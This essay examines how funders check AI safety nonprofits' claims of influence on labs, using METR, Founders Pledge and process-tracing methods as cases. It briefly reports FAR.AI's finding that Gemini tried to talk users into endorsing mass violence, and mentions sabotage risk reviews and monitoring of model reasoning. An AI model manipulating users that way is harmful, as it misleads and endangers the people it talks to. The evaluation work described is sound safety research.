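# Checking AI safety organisations' claims of influence on AI labs: lab testimony, policy texts and timelines

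## What AI safety organisations claim, and how funders check it now

AI safety organisations are nonprofits that try to reduce the chance of severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Some test AI models for dangerous abilities, and others draft standards or lobby governments. Much of this work is meant to influence the labs, the companies that develop the most capable ("frontier") AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The nonprofits depend on grants and donations, so they have to tell funders what the money achieved. They often make an influence claim, which is a statement that their work changed what a lab wrote, decided or did. A funder can check such a claim by questioning people at the lab, comparing the lab's policy texts before and after the change, and dating the steps by which the idea got from the nonprofit to the lab. Judging by what funders publish,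 they rarely make these checks or rarely write about them.

There are few funders, and Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy) is by far the largest. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund relies on a group of recommenders, and the Long-Term Future Fund takes applications all year, many for small projects. Founders Pledge and Giving What We Can direct money from a wider group of donors. A former Coefficient Giving grantmaker guessed in March 2026 that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants, and that they directed hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025.

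Unlike funders of malaria nets, who can look up malaria rates in the places that got the nets, funders of AI safety work cannot look up the rate of AI catastrophes. If none ever happens, nobody will know which grants deserve credit. In *Evaluation report*, an assessment of a Longview fund for Giving What We Can, Townsend (2023) wrote that experts often disagree on whether a given grant did good or harm, that it is hard to tell which work had which effect, and that the field has no agreed metrics. Donors accept what a lab tests, publishes or forbids as a stand-in because it is at least partly visible and is closer to the danger than a workshop or a citation count.

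Sometimes the substitute for evidence of influence is even weaker. In 2023, on its donor page about METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, Giving What We Can listed METR's existing partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic among the "positive indicators" of cost-effectiveness. The partnerships were a reasonable sign at the time that labs would give outside testers access at all, but they didn't show whether either company did anything differently afterwards.

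### What METR tells its donors

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a useful example because it works unusually closely with labs and writes regular reports for supporters. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) covers September to November of that year and also appeals for funding, stating that each of three lines of work could use on the order of $5 million in 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) covers March to June. Both reports mix quite different kinds of statements, which a donor who reads quickly will fail to distinguish.

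| Kind of statement | METR, autumn 2025 | METR, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work done | Review of Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report; evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before release; help for companies developing their safety policies; contributions to two standards on evaluations | First Frontier Risk Report; evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before release; review of an Anthropic assessment of risks from automated research |
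| Access granted | Implicit in the work before release | The most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with nonpublic information on their use; a METR researcher working for weeks inside Anthropic |
| A lab's words about METR | A statement by Anthropic, next to the item on the sabotage review | None |
| Change at a lab | None in METR's own words | None |

METR deserves credit for the restraint of its claim in the bottom row. Its staff wrote only that they had "continued to support AI companies" in developing company policies. This describes METR's work without claiming that it improved the policies.

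Funders need to assess organisations' access to labs with equal care. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) discloses that an Anthropic employee started a red-teaming collaboration with METR staff, which involved attacking the company's own systems to find weak points. It also says that the participating companies had no right to approve the industry-wide report, whereas some earlier arrangements had obliged METR to submit evaluation reports for review and approval. The collaboration suggests that someone at the lab already wanted the work, and the earlier arrangements suggest that a lab may have had a say in what an organisation published about it.

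Anthropic's statement is the only item in the 2025 report in a lab's own words. Because an organisation chooses which quotations go into its fundraising material, it is sensible to consult the lab's own account. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) presented the company's case that its deployed models carried a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful action by the model on its own initiative. Bowman and colleagues wrote that the exercise had led them to revise their threat models substantially and had supported changes in practice, including changes to training meant to make a model's reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. Labs rarely disclose this much publicly. But Bowman and colleagues credited both the drafting itself and their work with two review teams, one of them Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team, so METR's share of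 the influence could be most of it or very little.

METR's account partly matches Anthropic's. METR (2025) reported that it asked for more nonpublic evidence and received it in writing and in conversation, and that this led to several revisions of both Anthropic's report and its own review. Its summary recommends incident tracking, more tests and filtering training data, "and more". That list does not include the change in training that Anthropic singled out, although METR had criticised the company's claim about whether the model could hide its reasoning. A funder who wanted to credit METR with the training change would have to ask who raised it first.

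Revisions to a later document are easier to trace. METR (2026) published two reviews of the section on automated research in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, an original and an update. The update covered changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public version, though perhaps not in the same words, and an appendix to each review explains how the two reviews differ. Anyone can now compare the final text with both. Yet in the progress report that followed, METR gave this review only half a line, listing it among its other work.

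METR makes its largest claim in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which states that METR introduced the concept of a frontier safety policy in 2023. Such a policy is a lab's published document on how it will test for severe risks and respond to them. *Common Elements* dates the first pilot to September 2023 and counts twelve developers with such a policy at a time when Anthropic's was at version 2.2. If this is right, it is about as much adoption as any nonprofit in the field could hope for. But METR has an interest in the claim, several people could have had the idea at once, and only months passed between the idea and its first use.

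### Influence, adoption, contribution, counterfactual

Funders constantly confuse these words in their reports, as much as nonprofits do. Adoption is the simplest. A lab adopts an idea when it includes the idea in a published text or follows it in practice. It may do only one of these, because staff may ignore a published rule or follow an unpublished one. Evidence that a lab adopted an idea doesn't show what caused it to do so.

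Political scientists have a working definition of influence, which Dür (2008) adopts from earlier literature in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*. An actor has influence when its preferences about an outcome help to cause that outcome. The actor must therefore both want the outcome and contribute to it. A nonprofit that irritates a lab into shutting out all external testers has had an effect, but no influence in this sense, because it wanted the opposite.

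An organisation contributes to a lab's decision if it is one of several causes of that decision. The counterfactual is what the lab would have done, and when, without the organisation. An organisation can contribute a lot even if the lab would have done much the same thing around the same time without it.

The Harbour Institute, a made-up nonprofit, proposes in January that labs should report serious security incidents within 72 hours. In June a lab publishes a 72-hour rule, which counts as adoption. If the lab's head of security used the Institute's paper to win an argument with colleagues who preferred a week, the Institute also contributed to the rule. But if a new law would have forced the same rule on the lab in September, the counterfactual is the same rule three months later, and the Institute can claim credit only for those three months. That may be worth funding, but it is less than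 a donor would assume on reading "our proposal is now policy at a leading lab".

### Three ways of measuring influence

Researchers who study lobbying have worked on this problem for decades, with limited success. Dür reviewed attempts to measure what interest groups achieve in the European Union and found three approaches, each with a counterpart in checking claims of influence on labs.

The easiest method is to ask people. Researchers survey groups about their own influence or one another's, or survey informed observers about everyone's. This method is called attributed influence, and its one advantage is that a well-placed respondent can take every channel into account, including private conversations that left no written record. But it measures perceptions of influence. Dür reports that in European trade policy, non-governmental organisations complain that business has all the influence,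 while business lobbyists complain about the power of non-governmental organisations. For AI labs, the method relies on testimony from current or former employees, who have reasons both to overstate and to understate what an outsider did.

Another approach, process tracing, tries to reconstruct the steps between a group's effort and the decision. Dür's example is Maria Green Cowles's study of the European Round Table of Industrialists and the Single European Act, the treaty reform that relaunched European integration in the 1980s. Cowles's evidence was that the group had access to decision-makers, its ideas appeared in their decisions, and its activity coincided with the relaunch. The equivalent for a lab is a timeline of adoption. Process tracing tends to underestimate influence because at least one step usually happens in private, and a researcher who applies the method strictly will treat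 the missing evidence as a lack of influence.

It also lacks a standard for judging how much influence a group had. A forum of oil companies wanted to stop the EU from setting up a compensation fund for oil spills and to move decisions to the international level, and it achieved both. The case study still rated the forum as not particularly influential because it had affected only technical questions. Dür thinks that a group that got what it wanted should count as highly influential. A funder will face the same dispute when a nonprofit reports that it changed one definition in a lab's forty-page policy.

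The remaining approach ignores the process and compares the outcome with what each party wanted. Dür calls this the degree of preference attainment. Gerald Schneider and Konstantin Baltz applied a simple version to 15 legislative proposals of the European Commission, measuring how far the position of national ministries moved towards that of an interest group. Write *g* for what the group wanted, *b* for the position before and *a* for the position after. Then

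influence = |*g* − *b*| − |*g* − *a*|

which is the distance at the start minus the distance at the end. To take invented numbers for a lab: its draft policy promises a risk test every 12 months, the nonprofit asks for one every 3, and the final text has 6. The distance falls from 9 months to 3, so the score is 6. Comparing policy texts before and after is this method applied to documents.

The score is easy to calculate, but it would still be 6 if a regulator, a rival lab or the company's own engineers had brought about the change, so the approach tends to overestimate influence. It can also miss influence. If others were pressing the lab to drop the test altogether and the nonprofit only kept the 12 months in place, the nonprofit would score zero for what may have been the most valuable work of the year.

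Because process tracing tends to underestimate influence and preference attainment tends to overestimate it, Dür recommends using more than one method on the same case. One scheme, by Bas Arts and Piet Verschuren, combines the group's view of its own influence, the views of other key players, and the researcher's analysis of the process. Dür concedes that nobody has a good rule for what to do when the results conflict.

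Influence is harder to check at labs than in the EU because a lab usually shows outsiders only the finished policy, so the term *b* is missing. The Commission publishes a proposal, which anyone can compare with the final law. A lab's previous published policy can stand in for *b*, but the lab may have changed its position since then for its own reasons. Labs are easier in that a funder wants a verdict on one claim, and doesn't need the large samples that Dür needs to generalise.

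### What funders have published about their checks

Longview gives the fullest description of a procedure. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking*, staff ask early in an investigation what would happen if they did not recommend the grant, what its track record and weaknesses are, and why it might fail. Two team members must find the opportunity exceptional. The written recommendation includes the best case against the grant and numerical predictions of its effects. Afterwards, at regular check-ins with the grantee, staff go through five questions:

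- Has the grant made the world better, and how?
- How has it performed against expectations?
- Has it changed Longview's view of the area or type of work?
- Would Longview make the grant again?
- Should it consider a renewal?

An influence claim would presumably come up under the first of these questions, but Longview Philanthropy does not describe how its staff test the answer. The page mentions no conversations with lab employees or comparisons of lab documents, and the check-ins involve only the grantee. The counterfactual question covers what would happen without Longview's money, for instance whether another funder would step in, and not whether the grantee changed a lab. An organisation can depend wholly on a grant and have no effect on any lab. A Longview programme officer who posts as aog has added that Longview uses cost-effectiveness estimates, by a method somewhat different from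 that of the charity evaluator GiveWell. For work aimed at labs, any such estimate requires someone to supply a figure for how much the lab changed.

In 2023, Townsend evaluated what is now the Emerging Challenges Fund from outside Longview, checking Longview's grantmaking process rather than its grantees' influence on labs. He had partial or full access to the reasoning behind six past grants or investigations, and to follow-up documents for several of them. He also saw Longview's questionnaires for grantees, its internal process document and an annotated list of its advisers. His overall impression was favourable. His list of materials contains no interviews with lab staff and no lab policies, which is unsurprising because he had about 10 researcher-days per organisation, including planning and discussion. He acknowledged that Giving What We Can had itself set up the fund in 2022, and that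 he had seen plenty of indirect evidence of Longview's coordination with other funders but had not checked detailed examples.

Founders Pledge makes an influence claim on a grantee's behalf. Its *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) explains a grant of $500,000 to a team at FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. FAR.AI's evaluation had shown that Google's Gemini would try to talk users into endorsing mass violence, although it refused when asked for the same thing outright. According to the write-up, after FAR.AI disclosed the finding, Google developed its own manipulation tests and cut the share of such requests that Gemini complied with by more than 50 percentage points. The claim is specific and quantified, and it concerns Google's practice as well as its written policy. But it relies on the order of events, which doesn't establish that Google acted because of FAR.AI's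 disclosure.

Founders Pledge does not say who supplied the number or whether anyone at Google confirmed the connection. It mentions in the same write-up that Google is the only major lab whose published safety framework tracks persuasion and manipulation as a formal capability. If that entry predates FAR.AI's disclosure, Google may have been building such evaluations anyway, while a later date would strengthen the claim. The date is public and would take minutes to check. Founders Pledge also credits a second grantee, the EvalEval Coalition, with a data format that the US government's testing body CAISI has adopted, but again does not say how it knows.

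Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) is the most recent public retrospective that openly questions cause. The funder had put $1,186,000 into a research competition run by the Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. It asked which of the 37 funded projects would otherwise have gone without money (about eight were below the bar when it decided to contribute) and whether the competition had affected anything outside itself. On the second question, Open Philanthropy came close to document tracing. It noted that the computer scientist Stuart Russell had pressed for language similar to the competition's in a call for proposals by the US National Science Foundation, but it did not know whether the Foundation had approached him because of the competition. It also reported having no specific information on a causal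 link to a programme at the defence research agency DARPA.

Few funders have written so frankly since. Still, the evidence was thin. It consisted of the impressions of two staff members who had worked on the grant, the first-year reports of eight projects, and the Institute's counts of papers and workshops. The Institute's staff also reviewed the page before publication. The review concerned the growth of a research field, not a change at a lab, and it describes no interviews with lab employees.

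The same funder, now called Coefficient Giving, publishes its criteria for AI governance grants and says that it weighs them holistically. They include theory of change (the applicant's account of how the work leads to the result), track record and cost-effectiveness. It does not seem to have published how it verifies a track record at a lab. The former grantmaker mentioned above considers the funder's record strong, but says that many of its most impressive successes are too sensitive to describe. This may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund also lists theory of change and track record among its criteria in *Our grantmaking process*.

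The Long-Term Future Fund has described a scoring system in which a principal investigator rates each application from −5 to +5 and colleagues may add ratings. The fund pays if the average clears a threshold, which was between 2.0 and 2.5 for a long time and later rose to 2.9. The scale has no component for verified results. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one recommender told an applicant that, not being a Washington insider, the recommender had mainly deferred to what people there said. Testimony therefore enters these decisions informally and at second hand, in this case from people in government circles. Neither fund appears to have described questioning lab staff or comparing labs' policy texts.

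### The complaint that funders have no criteria

That applicant was the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that ran out of money and shut down in 2025. In June of that year, its head published a critique on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, which provides much of the funding for AI safety. He claimed that the major funders apply no formal criteria to most AI governance applications and that their staff fund whatever appeals to them.

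To support this, he went through LinkedIn profiles and official biographies at five funders (Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund). He found nobody working on AI safety grants who had made grants at a traditional foundation, though a handful had worked at mainstream charities in other roles. Longview employed someone with a decade of grantmaking experience at the Carnegie Corporation, but in nuclear security. The critic had spent five years helping to run grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 counties. Programmes there were scored on a written rubric and could earn, for example, up to 8 points for delivering as many apartments as they had pledged. He wants a similar rubric for AI, with counts of meetings, media citations and edits to bills.

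The rest of the case comes from his own dealings with the funders. Open Philanthropy turned the Center down in an email that mentioned its counterfactual impact, political aptitude and lobbying record, but gave no scores and didn't explain how anyone had assessed them. Longview wrote that the Center was doing good work but that other opportunities were more promising. The Long-Term Future Fund sent a form letter, and Macroscopic Ventures sent a few lines. Recommenders at the Survival and Flourishing Fund thought that other groups had achieved more "counterfactual policy changes" but named none.

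The critic showed all five funders his text a week before publication. Several people sent factual corrections, none of which, in his view, affected his main point. One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund denied that any functional fund has formalised criteria, and said that his fund deliberately employs people with different principles. Another had once favoured estimating how much catastrophic risk each project averts per dollar, but had since concluded that such calculations are too hard to get right and that grantmakers mostly have to make qualitative best guesses. A grantmaker whose fund the critic did not name objected that applicants would game any published target, for example by booking hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff.

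A rejected applicant is not a neutral witness, and rejection emails are poor evidence of a funder's internal process. Longview, at least, had more structure than the emails suggest: two years earlier, Townsend had seen a standard investigation template and an internal process document there, though a template is not a scoring rubric. The critic is still right about the missing explanations. A funder that rejects one group for weak counterfactual impact and funds another for strong counterfactual impact should be able to say which change it has in mind and how it knows.

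Rubrics probably would not fix this. The homelessness rubric worked because an inspector could count the apartments. Edits to a bill or a lab's safety policy can be counted too, but the count does not show who caused them, so a form with 8 points for "policy changes achieved" would reward whichever applicant made the boldest claims. The funder would have to establish who caused a change before awarding points for it.

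That takes staff time, and the funders' best reply, from the Long-Term Future Fund's side, was that very few qualified people want to make grants full-time. Assessing part-time candidates, they said, takes nearly as much effort as assessing full-time ones, who would do far more work. The critic replied that Open Philanthropy alone gave more than $100 million a year to AI governance, and that about half a percent of that would pay for at least a couple of employees to work only on criteria.

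## Breaking a claim into steps that leave evidence

METR's statement that it had supported AI companies in developing their safety policies would be true whatever the companies did with the support, so no evidence from a lab could contradict it. Before looking for evidence, a funder has to get the organisation to restate its claim in a form that could turn out false, naming who did what, which person or team at the lab received it, what changed there, and when.

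An invented version of METR's sentence might read: "In September two of our staff sent the policy team at Lab A written comments on a draft. The draft had a risk test every twelve months. The text that Lab A published in November has one every six months, as we had proposed." The funder can then ask to see the comments and the draft, and ask the team whether it received the comments. If the lab shared its draft in confidence, an organisation may be unable to publish such a sentence, but it can often say more to a funder in private. The funder should be wary if the organisation can't name even a team or a month.

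The restatement also needs a reason. In the World Bank's *Process Tracing Method in Program Evaluation*, Beach and Raimondo (2025) write each step as an actor, an action and a "because" clause that explains why one party's action would lead another to respond. "Lab A read our report and changed its policy" lacks that clause. A fuller version is "Lab A changed its policy because the report answered its lawyers' objection by showing how reviewers could work without seeing trade secrets." The funder can then ask the lawyers about it.

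### How much hangs on the verb

In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR asked people to stop describing it as having "audited" OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. It called the work informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or research collaborations. Its staff worked under nondisclosure agreements, with neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the labs what they found. Nobody formally expected the findings to inform the decision to release a model. METR also lacked the access that a proper evaluation needs. By OpenAI's own account, the testers of GPT-4 could not fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks) and never had the final version.

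If METR had audited GPT-4, a funder would expect to find that METR had access to the final model, that it reported to somebody outside OpenAI, and that OpenAI waited for the result before deciding on release. "Piloted an evaluation procedure" implies only that some tests took place. A donor who relied on the word "audited" would have credited METR with a check on OpenAI that METR itself says it did not provide. Lucas Sato of METR similarly wrote that its later evaluation of GPT-5 was "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact".

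METR's current description of its policy work is more ambiguous. METR says that it prototyped an approach in which developers scale their planned safeguards to measured capabilities, and that many developers "have since adopted policies built on this idea". This may simply mean that the policies came later and resemble the prototype. It could also mean that the people who drafted them took the approach from METR, directly or through another lab's policy. Donors may well take it to mean that the labs would have no such policies without METR. The words "since" and "adopted" support only the first reading, while "built on" somewhat favours the second.

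METR was more modest in an earlier text, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). The organisation, then called ARC Evals, warned that different parties might mean different things by "responsible scaling" and set out what it considered important about the idea. That suggests other bodies were also working with the concept at the time. A funder should ask METR which of the three readings it would defend, since each needs different evidence.

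### One claim in six steps

Suppose the Harbour Institute, the invented nonprofit from earlier, tells its donors, "Our report led Lab A to accept outside review of its risk reports." One real example of such a review is METR's March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6.

After a funder asks some questions, the Institute restates the claim in a form that requires six separate things to be true. It says that it sent the report to the head of safety policy at Lab A in March, that she used it in a proposal to the company's leadership, that the leadership approved outside review in June, and that the lab published the commitment in September. It also says that Lab A would not have made the commitment that year without the report.

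| Step | Trace it should leave | Who holds the trace |
|---|---|---|
| The Institute produced the idea | A dated draft or report containing the proposal, earlier than the lab's own plans for it | The Institute; the public, if published |
| The idea reached someone at Lab A | An email with the report attached, a reply, a calendar entry, meeting notes | The Institute and the lab |
| Lab staff used it | A proposal, slide or comment thread that cites the report or repeats its argument | The lab |
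| Those who decide accepted it | Minutes, a signed approval, an account from someone in the room | The lab |
| A text or practice changed | The policy before and after; a contract with a reviewer; a published review | The public, in part |
| The change would not have come then anyway | Earlier lab plans without outside review; no law about to require it; no similar pressure from elsewhere | Scattered |

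The Institute's own files cover the first two steps, and anyone can check much of the fifth. The third and fourth took place inside the lab, where influence claims usually become guesswork. The last step isn't an event that an email or minute could record, so a funder has to infer it from how things stood at the lab before the report arrived.

A long chain of steps is also less certain than it seems, because the doubts about each step compound. If a funder is 90% sure of each of six steps, given the ones before it, the probability that the whole claim is true is 0.9⁶, or about 53%.

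Checking all six steps with equal care would waste time. The World Bank paper recommends concentrating on a few key episodes, which evaluators find by asking what was blocking the change and which interaction overcame it. If Lab A's engineers had wanted outside review for years but the lawyers had blocked it, the key episode is the one in which the lawyers gave way, and a warm reception from the engineers would be very weak evidence of influence.

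### Four tests for a piece of evidence

Process tracing, one of the three approaches that Dür compared, tests a claim by looking for the evidence that each step should have left. Political scientists sort that evidence with four tests that originated with Stephen Van Evera. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) classifies the tests by whether failing one rules the claim out and whether passing it is enough to establish the claim.

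- A straw-in-the-wind test is neither necessary nor sufficient. Passing makes the claim a little more plausible and failing makes it a little less so.
- A hoop test is necessary. Failing eliminates the claim, but passing only keeps it in play.
- A smoking-gun test is sufficient. Passing confirms the claim, while failing weakens it only somewhat, since plenty of guilty people are not standing there with the gun.
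- A doubly decisive test is both. Passing confirms the claim and eliminates its rivals, and failing eliminates the claim.

Real evidence is seldom so absolute, and in a 2019 addendum Collier recommends later work that treats both questions as matters of degree. The likelihood ratio does this with a single number. It states how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

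likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence, if the claim is false)

Evidence with a ratio above 1 favours the claim, and evidence with a ratio below 1 counts against it. Evidence with a ratio of 1 is useless, however impressive it looks. Failing to find evidence also has a ratio, calculated from the probabilities of not finding it. The table applies the four tests to the Harbour Institute's claim, using invented probabilities that assume the funder has the access needed to look for the evidence.

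| Test | Evidence | If true | If false | Ratio if found | Ratio if missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw-in-the-wind | A researcher at Lab A praised the report online in April | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 0.88 |
| Hoop | The head of safety policy had the report before the June decision | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Smoking-gun | Her proposal quotes the report and copies its unusual rule for choosing reviewers | 20% | 1% | 20 | 0.81 |
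| Doubly decisive | Full minutes show that the leadership refused outside review in February and reversed itself in June, with the report as the only stated reason | 95% | 1% | 95 | 0.05 |

Funders should run the hoop test first because it takes little effort. If the report reached Lab A in July, after the decision, the claim fails and nobody has to negotiate access to minutes. Passing the test adds little support for the claim, because people who work on safety policy receive a lot of reports. Yet "they had our report before they decided" sounds persuasive in a grant renewal.

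A smoking gun is worth searching for even though the funder will probably not find one. In the table, it exists in only a fifth of the cases where the claim is true, so its absence barely counts against the claim. The doubly decisive test works only if the lab keeps full minutes and the funder sees all of them. According to BetterEvaluation, a website for evaluators, evidence of this kind is rarely available for evaluations.

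Which test a clue belongs to depends on what the investigator already knows. Collier illustrates this with "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story in which a racehorse vanishes and its trainer, who was carrying a surgical knife, dies of a blow to the head. If it is extremely unusual for a trainer to carry such a knife, the knife is a smoking gun for the theory that he meant to injure the horse. If it is only a bit unusual, the knife is a straw in the wind. Likewise, the Harbour Institute's rule for choosing reviewers is strong evidence only if nobody else has proposed it. A funder who doesn't know the field's literature will overrate a phrase that half a dozen organisations use.

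Holmes reaches his verdict by elimination. He rules out two suspects with strong tests, then uses weaker clues to conclude that the horse did it. Several tests can be doubly decisive together in this way even when none of them is alone. But elimination works only if the list of suspects is complete, and an outsider can't list everyone who might have persuaded a company's leadership. A funder who lacks access to a lab may still be tempted to reason this way, concluding that a report led to a commitment because no law was coming and no rival had made the same commitment.

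"If false" also covers several situations. Lab A may have planned outside review all along, or a different nonprofit may have made the case for it. The evidence may be more probable in one situation than in another, so a funder should say which rival explanation the ratio compares with the claim. A rival explanation can also be true alongside the claim, as Collier's addendum credits Sherry Zaks with showing. For example, Lab A's head of safety policy may have wanted outside review for years and still have needed the report to win the argument.

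### When missing evidence counts

Missing evidence counts against a claim to the extent that the funder would have found it if the claim were true. TASO's *Process tracing briefing*, from a British centre for evidence on higher education, gives an example from the political scientists Andrew Bennett and Jeffrey Checkel. Someone who feels in a pocket for change and finds none has strong evidence that the pocket holds no change, because such an easy search would almost certainly have found any.

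The Harbour Institute says it sent its report by email. If that email exists, the Institute has, say, a 95% chance of finding it in its own outbox. If it was never sent, nobody will find it. Failing to find it therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.05 ÷ 1, which is strong evidence against the Institute's account. But if the funder would have only a 2% chance of seeing an internal memo at Lab A even if it existed, not seeing the memo has a ratio of 0.98 ÷ 1, and the funder has learned almost nothing.

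Secrecy does hide real evidence of influence. Before publishing the weights of its model gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI invited METR to criticise its tests of the model. When METR wrote up the exercise, it wanted to mention differences between an early draft of OpenAI's paper and the published version, to show how the company had responded to one recommendation. According to METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025), OpenAI asked it to remove the passage because the company treats the content of drafts as confidential. Such a comparison is about the best possible evidence for the fifth step, but the public can't see it, so it would be a mistake to hold its absence against METR.

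METR also handled the gap well by stating in a footnote that the passage had existed, what it concerned and why it was gone. A funder can likewise ask any organisation what kind of document would show its influence, who has that document, and who could confirm that it exists. Confidentiality may explain why a nonprofit can't produce a lab's memos and minutes, but not why it has no notes of its own meetings.

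Organisations tend to adjust their story when an expected trace is missing. For example, the Harbour Institute might now say that it never emailed the report and that its director explained the idea over dinner at a conference. This may be true, but it is a new claim, and the TASO briefing advises that the bigger the modification, the more important it is to derive new predictions and test them. Here, an evaluator could check whether the lab's head of safety policy attended the conference and whether the director wrote to anyone about the dinner afterwards. Without such checks, an organisation could explain away every missing trace, and its claim could never be shown to be false.

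### How World Bank evaluators traced policy advice

The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group has used process tracing on a problem much like a funder's. The Bank had given a middle-income country data and policy advice, including a major report on its economic problems, and the evaluators wanted to know whether this had made the country's policies more coherent. The government was sensitive about outside intervention, so it had reasons to keep quiet about foreign advice, as a company might. Beach and Raimondo describe the case without naming the country.

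The evaluators began with a timeline of protests, speeches, parliamentary decisions and reports, including those of other bodies, and then looked for the obstacles. At first, policymakers hadn't recognised that the country's development model had a problem. According to the World Bank paper, an international comparison of national wealth got their attention by showing that the country ranked well against its neighbours once the figures included intangible capital. The authorities then asked the Bank for a diagnosis. Bank staff had to make it frank enough to be useful without crossing the government's red lines, and the advice still had to get into the final reform document.

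Despite many attempts, the evaluators never interviewed the national officials who had advised the head of state. A domestic think tank had reached similar conclusions to the Bank's, and early evidence suggested that its ideas might have mattered more. The think tank answered the evaluators' questions with a short, mostly vague written statement. Bank staff remembered meeting the think tank about once a month, but years later they had forgotten the details.

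So the World Bank evaluators turned to drafts. Using the think tank's older publications as a baseline, they mapped when each idea first appeared in successive versions of the Bank's report and in the think tank's own report. Many ideas were missing from the older publications but appeared in the Bank's early drafts and again in what the think tank later gave the government. The evaluators had at first taken the think tank for a competitor, but they concluded that it had been a second channel for the Bank's ideas.

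The head of state had also cited the Bank, and specific problems it had identified, in an official speech to justify a change of direction. The evaluators had not expected this from a government with such sensitivities. The final reform framework also contained specific wording and combinations of ideas that suggested it had drawn on the Bank's report. The evaluators, who had started out rather sceptical, concluded that the advice had "very probably" worked as they had theorised, which means a probability of about 80% on their scale.

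This is encouraging for funders, who will also have good access to the adviser's side and little to the recipient's. But the Bank's own evaluation arm did the assessment, and nobody outside can recheck the drafts because the country is anonymous. The evaluators also had a final reform document, a speech and a think tank's publications, all produced by the people the adviser was trying to influence. A funder of AI safety work will often lack this kind of evidence.

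The method has limits even with better access. According to the World Bank paper, it can't estimate how large an effect was, it takes considerable time and resources, and its findings from one case don't carry over to others without comparison. The verdict also concerned how the Bank's ideas got into the reforms, and doesn't establish what the reforms would have been without them. A similar result for the Harbour Institute's claim would support the first five steps but provide much less evidence about the sixth.

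### Contribution analysis

Contribution analysis puts the other possible causes on the table earlier. Kane, Levine and colleagues, in *Contribution Analysis in Policy Work*, apply it to advocacy in the United States and list six steps, plus a seventh on using the results:

1. Set out the question of cause and effect.
2. Write down the theory of change and the risks to it, including rival explanations.
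3. Gather the existing evidence.
4. Assemble the contribution claim and assess it, along with the challenges to it.
5. Look for additional evidence.
6. Revise and strengthen the account.
7. Use the findings to review, learn and improve the programme.

The second step helps most. A funder who only follows the Harbour Institute's trail might find every document, from the March email to the September policy, and never learn that Lab A's lawyers had warned the leadership in April about a law that would require outside review. Having "a law was coming" on the list from the start gives the funder a reason to look for that warning. In the fourth and fifth steps, the funder then puts further effort into whichever part of the story is weakest, which is useful when they have only days for the job.

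An organisation can carry out this analysis on itself, but the instruction to "strengthen" the account is then a little worrying, because a nonprofit whose grant renewal depends on the result will find it easier to strengthen its story than to abandon it. The funder should at least write the list of rival explanations itself, or ask another organisation in the field to do so.

"Contribution" is also an easy standard to meet. *Monitoring and evaluation of policy influence and advocacy* (Tsui, Hearn and Young, 2014) describes a continuing debate among evaluators over how far they can attribute a change to one intervention, or whether they should speak only of its contribution. Speaking only of contribution makes sense for an evaluator studying one new law and a dozen campaigners. It is less satisfactory for a funder choosing between two grants, because nearly everyone involved contributed something.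 The funder still needs at least a rough view of what the lab would have done otherwise.

### Why the funder needs the full list of recommendations

Everything so far takes one claim and tests it. But the organisation chose which claim to present, and it presumably picked one that looked good. Imagine that the Harbour Institute made ten recommendations to Lab A, each of which had a 10% chance of matching the lab's next policy by pure coincidence. If the matches are independent of each other, the chance of at least one is

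1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

So 65% of the time, an organisation with no influence could truthfully report that the lab's new policy contained something it had recommended. About 26% of the time, it would have two or more matches. With twenty recommendations, the chance of at least one match rises to 88%. The donor sees one striking match but not the nine recommendations missing from the policy. In practice the matches won't be fully independent, since a lab that is tightening its policy for its own reasons may match several recommendations at once, so a cluster of matches is weaker evidence of influence than it looks.

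METR's full list of recommendations on gpt-oss has 17 items, 6 of them marked highly urgent. METR reports that OpenAI claimed to have incorporated 9 of the 17, but METR's own table lists 8 as incorporated (5 of the 6 urgent items and 3 of the other 11). On either count, the full list lets a funder see that OpenAI did not incorporate about half of the recommendations, which a selection of highlights would not show.

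METR and OpenAI count "implemented" recommendations differently. METR had asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as highly capable, and judged that OpenAI had only partly addressed this because the company had still not published any. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, the document that accompanied the release, lists a clarification of the criteria among the recommendations the company had implemented. Counting that item as implemented would bring METR's total to 9, though neither organisation says that this explains the gap between the two counts.

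The model card also shows why credit is hard to divide. OpenAI had three outside reviewers and reports their results together, without specifying who asked for what. It acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent. Some of the changes altered the tests themselves, such as new training data on finding errors in laboratory protocols, while others only clarified the paper's wording. Coincidence is less of a concern here because OpenAI told METR which items it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Even so, the share of recommendations adopted doesn't necessarily reflect their value. OpenAI's guidelines allowed only proposals that it could carry out within 14 business days, which excluded anything more ambitious before METR began.

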